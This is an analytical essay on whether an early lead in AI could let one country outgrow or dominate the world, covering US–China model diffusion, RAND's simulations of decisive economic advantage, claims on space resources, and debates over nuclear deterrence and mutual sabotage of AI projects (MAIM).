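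He conceded that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and copying could then be too slow. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, with followers reaching about the same standard. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, the followers could catch up. Companies such as ASML could also demand a large part of the leader's gains, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

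Much therefore depends on how fast the leader can build things before its rivals' AI improves. If other countries' output stayed constant, a country with a quarter of world output would have to double its production about every four months to equal the rest of the world combined within six months. A country with 5 per cent would have to double its production about every six weeks. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent engineers might manage such a pace. Davidson thought it hard to know whether factories and robots could double in under three months so soon after the software explosion.

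### The gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026

In late 2026 the United States led China in AI by about six months, close to the lead in that exchange. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models match American models from six and a half months earlier. It also estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Such a large advantage in the main input to AI has produced only a short lead, which is good evidence that technology currently spreads quickly.

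Some measures show a smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models scored 6 per cent lower than American ones in June 2026, compared with 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 per cent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, as nearly equal to Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost.

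The results vary because the tests differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on one broad index and the best American model 65, a shortfall of 28 per cent. The organisation behind that index had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores. Readers can also learn little from a percentage about how long a follower needs to catch up, especially when both sides are close to a test's maximum score. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the policy researcher Zilan Qian points out that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models months behind, even as commentators kept describing China as catching up.

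Davidson's argument depends more on how far behind China would be without American help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates 13 to 14 months, instead of the actual six or seven. According to the article, Chinese developers learn from American ones which methods work, read American research, hire people familiar with the same ideas and buy similar training data for less. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with its models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

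Whether a country led by six months or 13 would matter little if economies grew by 3 per cent a year. If output doubled every two months, a six-month lead would mean three doublings, or a factor of eight, and a 13-month lead would mean a factor of about 90. This is only an illustration, because a lead in AI models is not the same as a lead in factories, but it shows why a country that wanted to outgrow the world would care so much about stopping others from copying its models.

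The United States has tried to do so mainly by restricting chips, but the restrictions have left gaps. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law covered selling those chips but not renting them remotely. Anthropic argues that closing such gaps and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy because it competes with Chinese developers, but the lower end of its range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

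The US government later tightened its rules on renting out chips, and American developers made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, and that the gap could widen to nine months. This suggests that a determined government can slow diffusion, but only to a limited extent. The measures might add two or three months to the lead, and they have not stopped China from developing advanced models.

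Blocking sales of the models themselves has been harder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone, according to Axios. By November a later version of Fable was the leading publicly available model. Meanwhile the Japanese company Sakana AI had begun selling a system that switches between several public models, which it advertised as a way to get the best performance without depending on any model a government might restrict.

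American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese AI models, according to El Financiero. It reports that the start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to one. Such companies would probably oppose a ban on Chinese models, much as Davidson expects exporters to oppose limits on their sales.

All this evidence concerns AI that still needs people to sell, study and improve it. It supports Davidson's view that diffusion is strong by default and that only a large public effort could hold it back. It can't settle whether Kokotajlo is right about a later stage, when a government might keep its best systems to itself and use them to design products that nobody outside could understand in time.

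### Why a winning bloc might split

If an alliance outgrew the rest of the world, its members would have to worry that some of them would do the same to the others. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after seven such rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

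Davidson gives four reasons why the fear might not stop them. Some groups take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do even though they set an example for the next coup. AI might let allies make binding commitments never to split. A bloc of democracies might hold together through shared beliefs and see no equally strong reason to exclude one of its own members. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing.

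Shared beliefs have a mixed record, since democracies have imposed tariffs and export restrictions on one another. These beliefs might do more to keep democracies cooperating while they face a common rival than after that rival no longer matters. The argument about government power is stronger for a single country, but it assumes that the people who control the most productive AI could not also take over the government.

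The number of people in control would depend on who outgrew the world. A democratic alliance would involve many governments and, through them, hundreds of millions of voters. It would also have the most trouble keeping its technology from spreading, because each member would have its own companies and reasons to trade with outsiders. A dictatorship could prevent the spread more easily, and might be run by a handful of people. Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world too, though he considers this less likely.

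### Claiming the resources of space

Growth on Earth would not continue forever. Once the leading country had discovered nearly everything that technology allows, other countries could gradually learn the same things, and its advantage would shrink. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output at its peak might then lose most of its lead, unless it had already used that lead to take control.

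Davidson also argues that the leader could claim resources nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. A country that controlled more than 99.9 per cent of the solar system's resources might also be able to secure those beyond it.

Such claims could make a lead permanent even if they did not help create it. Suppose every country takes resources in space in proportion to its output. A country with 90 per cent of world output takes 90 per cent of the new resources, so its share does not change. When the others later catch up by copying its technology, they have only a tenth of the energy and materials to use it on, and they can't copy those.

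The race for space would let one country dominate only if a moderate lead could win a disproportionate share, for instance if a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Davidson thinks this is plausible because the first to arrive may have an advantage, but he leaves the question open. Other countries would have strong reasons to object before it was too late, but the leader might reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth. If they believed it, they would keep their territory and governments, but their share of humanity's resources would fall to almost nothing.

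That arrangement would not yet be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because the other states would still tax and govern their own people. It would become one if the leader could also stop any of them from threatening its position, perhaps by controlling who could leave Earth. The leader's own settlers might be harder to control than foreign states. Radio signals can take several hours to reach the outer planets, so settlements there would have to make many decisions for themselves, and a colony that broke away would take its resources with it.

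## RAND's simulations of whether an early AI lead lasts

Davidson and Kokotajlo both think that one country might outgrow the rest of the world, but they disagree about how much copying by rivals would hold it back. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) simulated whether an early lead lasts, running his model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. But Sytsma chose assumptions that made AI progress feed on itself in more than 60 per cent of the runs, and without that feedback a 100-fold gap was rare.

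Sytsma says that a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, by contrast, is a lead already large enough for world domination. A decisive economic advantage can start from a modest lead, and the country that has it might never dominate anyone.

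### How one gap widens another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs. It tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology (T), the amount of AI labour deployed (D), hardware such as chips and data centres (H), other capital (K) and income per person (Y).

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two economies are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and 16-fold after two.

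With slightly simplified symbols, the equations are:

Yearly change in T = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

Yearly change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

Yearly change in H = ψ + μY + λ₃H

Y = αK + (1 − α)(T + D)

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They widen the gaps for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation, and then fade.

The three λ terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader build even better AI, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. He always sets λ₂ and λ₃ to be negative, so gaps in deployment and hardware shrink unless something else widens them.

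The other terms connect the gaps. Running AI on a large scale produces data and experience that improve it, and β measures the strength of this effect. Only AI that is running produces them, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. Better AI is also worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, the τ term holds deployment back.

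Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. When investors react quickly, capital grows in step with productivity and the income gap is T + D. When they react slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap by 7 to 12 per cent of the difference each year. If hardware is scarce, H replaces D in the income equation.

### When a lead grows by itself

Once the head start has faded, the strength of these connections decides whether the lead fades too. If hardware is plentiful, it does so when both of these conditions hold:

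λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The first requires the combined technology and deployment gaps to shrink on their own. The second requires this shrinkage to outweigh what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a loop in which wider use improves AI, which in turn leads to wider use.

If hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment instead. Income buys hardware, the hardware runs more AI, the experience improves the technology, and better technology raises income. The lead then fades if:

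λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

Another condition, that τ exceeds λ₂, always holds in the simulations because λ₂ is negative. The table applies the second condition in each pair to Sytsma's four illustrative cases.

| Case | λ₁ and λ₂ | β and ρ | Plentiful hardware: λ₁λ₂ against βρ | Scarce hardware: λ₁(λ₃ + μ) against βμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.0625 > 0.005, fades | 0.06 > 0.0005, fades |
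| Stable gap | −0.15, −0.15 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.0225 < 0.08, widens | 0.015 > 0.01, fades |
| Development flywheel | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.04 < 0.81, widens | 0.02 < 0.09, widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.01 < 0.01, widens | 0.005 < 0.015, widens |

In the development flywheel case, the follower copies quickly enough that the technology gap would shrink by almost a fifth each year if nothing else affected it. But the feedback loop between use and improvement is much stronger than the copying. With unlimited hardware, the equations imply that the gaps, measured on a log scale, eventually double about once a year, so a twofold lead would become 16-fold in two years. Scarce hardware slows this to a doubling every four and a half years, but the gaps still grow because the leader can afford to buy more hardware.

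In the stable gap case, the gaps would keep widening if hardware were plentiful, but scarcity prevents this. Sytsma describes the result as a lasting but limited lead. His equations imply that the gaps eventually close, but they take about 32 years to halve, so little of this narrowing appears within 20 years.

In this model, an intelligence explosion is enough to make a lead grow, whatever the other numbers are. If λ₁ is positive, λ₁λ₂ is negative, because λ₂ is always negative. The second condition then fails, because βρ can't be less than zero. The conditions for scarce hardware fail for similar reasons. A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion, since the development flywheel fails the same test with a negative λ₁.

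Slow investment does not keep the follower from falling behind either. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not affect whether the technology gap widens.

### What happened in the 4,000 runs

Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and paired each head start with both fast and slow investment. He ran each of the eight combinations 500 times, with new random values for the other terms, and followed each run for 20 simulated years.

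| Head start | Fast investment: lead fades | Fast investment: 100-fold gap | Slow investment: lead fades | Slow investment: 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining 28 per cent of runs, the gap was on course to widen, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. These gaps count as decisive economic advantages under Sytsma's definition, although they would look fairly ordinary to a government.

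To build an economy 100 times the size of the follower's in 20 years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If it then spent 10 per cent of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

The length of the head start had little effect on how many leads faded. This is consistent with the conditions above, which don't include the head start's length. It had more effect on how large the growing leads were by year 20.

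Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the development flywheel alone, because a leader that rapidly expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware. In a newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

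The newsletter also concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", but the simulations give this only weak support. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws, or about 2,500 runs, should have had an intelligence explosion built in. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 of the roughly 1,500 others, or about one in 18. The headline result is therefore weak evidence for anyone who doubts that AI will improve itself in this way.

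### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma then repeated the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, this time having the follower act once the leader was five times richer. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

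| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs with an intelligence explosion where strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years. Without an explosion, the average delay was 6.9 years, though the figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

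Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma set its strength. Even the strong version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, while the simulations use positive values as high as 0.5, so it can stop AI progress from driving further progress only where that feedback was already weak. Nobody knows how much real chip controls would lower λ₁, and a policy that lowered it by 0.2 would presumably do much better.

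A follower might also have nothing to deny the leader, since it can withhold only what it or its allies supply. American chip controls are the reverse case, in which the leader restricts the follower.

Sytsma mainly advises followers to act early. He reports that weak measures taken early work better than strong measures taken late, because the gap is smaller and the feedback has had less time to build up. The clearest support comes from the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial succeeded about 25 per cent of the time if it began early. In the other runs, early action mattered more for weak and medium denial than for strong denial, which lost little by waiting at first and still worked in 93 per cent of cases when it began at a fivefold gap.

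Sytsma acknowledges that acting early means acting before anyone can be sure the lead will last, but says that waiting for certainty has a downside too. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about what states will do if they expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. They think an all-out race driven by that belief would seriously endanger the United States, and they want its government to put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning.

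Rivals might instead agree to hold back, but this could also become harder with time. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Sytsma and Alvin Moon use game theory to study when such an agreement would last. For it to last, each side must be able to detect and punish cheating. As AGI comes to seem close, there is less time left to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment deters less.

### Where the numbers came from

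Sytsma took some of his ranges from history. For example, he based the rate at which deployment gaps close on the spread of smartphones, and the rate for hardware on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. He found no precedent for β and ρ, which drive the development flywheel, so he used the full range from 0 to 1.

The upper limit for λ₁ matters most, and it depends on two guesses. Sytsma started from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and that automated research could make this progress about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress counts towards a country's overall technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. This gives 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2.

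This calculation also doesn't match how the model uses its result. The calculation describes a technology gap that widens by about 0.5 a year whatever its size, but in the model, a λ₁ of 0.5 makes the gap widen by half its current size each year. The two agree when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's, but beyond that point the model widens the gap faster than the calculation justifies. Correcting this wouldn't rule out extreme results, since a gap that widened by a steady 0.5 a year would still make the leader's technology 100 times as good as the follower's in about nine years.

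Sytsma treated every value within a range as equally likely, so the share of runs with a given outcome depends on where he set the limits and is not the probability of that outcome. If he had ended the range for λ₁ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, only a quarter of the draws would have included an intelligence explosion. He presents the results as a description of how such a competition could work, not as a forecast.

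The simulations also assume generous head starts. With average values, a two-year head start would make the leader about seven times richer than the follower under fast investment, before any feedback or catching up. The same economy also starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware in every run, whereas today neither the United States nor China leads in everything. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, yet the best American model was only 2.7 per cent better, and China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

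Sytsma argues in his newsletter that countries with similar models could still have different economies, because one could pull ahead in using AI and building data centres. That country might not be the one with the best models, however. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) describes a different simulation, in which the United States keeps a steady lead in output as long as AI assists human workers. Once AI works independently, China has more potential to catch up, because its AI agents multiply and improve quickly.

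Followers may also copy faster than Sytsma assumed. Even at the fastest rate in his range, halving a technology gap takes more than two years. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that a developer 10 points further behind its best rival in a category of test improved by 4.8 points more with its new models. Test scores are a poor proxy for a country's productivity, but the lead of American models has stayed limited so far. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

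The model's λ terms stay constant however large the gap becomes. If followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, fewer leads would grow. Sytsma notes that the leads that still grew would approach a very large but finite gap instead of widening forever.

He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In an appendix he relaxes this and finds that extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but that this effect disappears as AI becomes abundant. The effect disappears only if people and AI can replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution above one. If the elasticity is below one, as it is between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, the same formula implies that each addition of AI raises output by less and less, and a leader could stall well short of a 100-fold gap.

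The model leaves out other countries, alliances and trade in goods, so a follower cannot join forces with anyone or buy what it can't make. Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, but does not specify who the operators are. The equations would be the same whether the leading economy was an alliance of democracies or a dictatorship run by five people.

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage gives a country the resources to dominate, but not necessarily the desire to do so or the ability to force others to obey. The follower in his model never goes to war to stop the leader. A real follower might have nuclear weapons, and it would have more reason to threaten to use them while the leader was only a few times richer than after the leader had become 100 times richer.

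## Military superiority over nuclear-armed rivals

Even a country with a hundred times its rival's income could not give that rival orders if the rival could destroy its cities in retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons. A leader in AI that wanted to create a singleton would have to disarm the others, shield itself from their missiles or get them to give way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might manage this, but that its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being attacked.

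Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. Some of their critics think nuclear forces could survive even a superintelligent attacker. Many also doubt that threats of sabotage would work.

### The claim that a short lead could win

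Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months. He thought that within years, armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed", even if they had nuclear weapons. His examples of military advantages include superhuman hacking, billions of drones and much better missile defence. After an industrial explosion, robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

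In this argument, the leader is months ahead in AI but would need years to use that lead to transform warfare. A superintelligence might design a new sensor in a day, but somebody would still have to build it, test it and put enough copies in the ocean. The rival's AI would improve in the meantime. A six-month lead would therefore be decisive only if the leader could field its new weapons very quickly, hold back the rival's AI, or keep improving its own so fast that every countermeasure came too late.

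Hendrycks and colleagues share much of Aschenbrenner's view of the weapons. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", military superiority that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome those deterrents. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. That comparison suits a strategic monopoly better than subnuclear dominance, because the Aztecs could not strike Spain.

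### What would have to fail for nuclear deterrence to fail

A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return, which is called a second strike. For a second strike to work, some weapons must escape destruction, an order to fire must reach them, and some of their warheads must get past the attacker's defences. An attacker could in principle succeed by blocking any one of these steps completely, or each of them partly.

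- **Concealment.** Submarines hide in the ocean, and mobile missiles move around on land. AI might find them by picking faint traces out of huge amounts of sensor data.
- **Command and control.** Leaders need to know that an attack has begun and to communicate with their forces. Hacking might block their orders, or deception might hide the attack until too late.
- **Penetration of defences.** Missile defences today can't stop a large attack. Better sensors and far more interceptors might change that.

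Destroying nearly all of a rival's weapons is much easier than destroying all of them. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The last column of the table adds 100 mobile launchers.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines and 100 launchers |
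|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Missile defence would help against weapons that survived a first strike, but it too would have to be almost perfect. If one submarine escaped and fired 80 warheads, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would have only about a 45 per cent chance of stopping them all. The attacker would also have to deal with other nuclear powers. Even a 90 per cent chance of disarming each of eight states would give only a 43 per cent chance of disarming all eight.

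These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and AI might make that assumption wrong. An attacker that relied on a new kind of sensor might find either all of the submarines or none. If the sensor had a 95 per cent chance of working, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten submarines and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The attacker could test the sensor by secretly tracking submarines for months, but it could not rehearse the whole attack without starting a war.

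In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed. A state can keep its nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks, which makes them hard to hack. Delaney expects that more speculative ways of disabling missiles before launch would miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. In an earlier article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney likewise argued that states could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike, even if they did not lead in AI.

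A few surviving missiles might also be enough to destroy the leader's advantage in AI. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks that a few of these explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile if a rival launched several.

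Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the leader's main advantage would be how fast it could develop and field new weapons, more than any particular weapon. This partly answers Delaney, since a rival that protected its missiles from one method of attack might soon face another. But the rival could still retaliate if only a few of its missiles survived, so the leader would have to destroy or stop almost all of them at its first attempt. No public evidence shows that any AI could do this, though nobody can rule it out for a system far more capable than today's.

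### The threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires only that governments fear superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence, even if nobody knows whether it would. A rival that builds superintelligence may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and may put everyone in danger if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states would rather disable a rival's project than wait, and that a government which expected this would hesitate to start one.

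Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They also expect a country's allies to worry, because a loss of control over the superintelligence would threaten them as well.

The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. The last resort would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures would give the other side a chance to stop before it suffered worse ones.

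Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would attack a rival's AI project before it produced a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the victim of sabotage need not know who did it, since the prospect of losing the project would itself be a deterrent.

To maintain the arrangement, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell each other which projects they would attack, prepare the means to do so, build data centres away from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's AI projects. Delaney adds that a government in favour of MAIM should avoid giving its AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who couldn't spy on a project or hack it might bomb it instead. It would be hard to win domestic support for this, since weaker security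 would also make it easier for rivals to steal the technology.

### Seeing a bid in time

Rivals can't sabotage a project they don't notice. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they might well miss one, because chips, computing power and data centres are fairly easy to count but may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than American ones, partly because of better algorithms. A foreign intelligence service might miss a similar advance on the way to superintelligence.

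A state could also wrongly conclude that a rival is close to superintelligence. Arnold imagines American analysts making this mistake when they see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. If such a mistake led each side to believe the other was about to attack, each would have a reason to attack first.

It is also unclear when to act. Hendrycks has proposed treating an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people, as a red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that by then it might be too late, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. By May 2026, Anthropic was describing AI as increasingly involved in developing new models. This supports Abecassis's point about small steps, although moving from AI that assists people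 to fully autonomous research would still be a large change.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also say that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Deterrence may explain this, but rivals may also have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

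Inspections would make a bid easier to detect, but governments would first have to agree to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would have to threaten projects it couldn't yet see to gain the right to inspect them. It might instead have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look much more like blackmail.

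A rival's spies could also steal the technology they found. Arnold fears that this would increase tensions, since a government couldn't tell whether spies were watching for a threat or trying to copy its technology. However, a reader defending *Superintelligence Strategy* in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that theft is a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Stealing a finished model might stop a bid for dominance as effectively as destroying a data centre, if the thief had enough chips to run it.

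### Stopping the project and making the threat believable

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy targets. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most companies have weak security, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could protect its projects better, but this would take time and money away from research.

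Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he and two RAND colleagues had earlier, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects that cyberattacks would also do only partial damage. It notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and operators can switch off computers before an attack spreads.

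Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. The sample was small, and the outcome depended partly on the assumptions of whoever ran the exercises. If sabotage slowed both countries equally, it would not reduce the leader's advantage.

A delay on one side could matter more. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an online national security magazine, cited estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranging from about three to seven months. A six-month interruption of American progress could therefore erase most or all of that lead if China kept working. MIRI treats delay as a weakness of MAIM because the prospect of a delay might not deter a determined government. But a delay could still prevent dominance if the saboteur had an AI project close behind. Russia, which has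 no comparable project, would gain much less. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

The threat must also remain credible when the other side threatens to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that provoking such a response was riskier than living under American dominance. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more dangerous.

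Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a government. The earlier RAND critique observed that a government which stopped its project to avoid sabotage would lose the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could still push such a government towards safer methods and make it spend resources on protection. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider stronger action. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it implies that the policy might end in the war it was supposed to avoid.

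Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happen, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

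Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. But his second estimate already includes such a delay, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of a delay and about a 25 per cent chance of both a delay and the United States backing down. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

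So far neither government seems to expect the sudden defeat that would justify such attacks. According to Mazarr, most reports say Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also spread out and protect its own systems and keep the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience and defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

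This would make war by mistake less likely, but it would also protect a project that really was a bid for dominance. The other countries would then have to rely on their nuclear forces and other defences, and on Mazarr being right that no single breakthrough could disarm them.

### How slowly armed forces take up AI

Current experience suggests that armed forces take a long time to get new weapons to soldiers. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief argued that an American lead of a few months in AI meant almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. In January of that year, the American defence secretary had signed a strategy that put speed first, but according to the article, the budget did not reflect that priority.

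Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. Battlefield AI needs clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and people who will answer for its mistakes. It also has to work with much older equipment.

Another obstacle is that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provided its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces couldn't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the project was still at an early stage.

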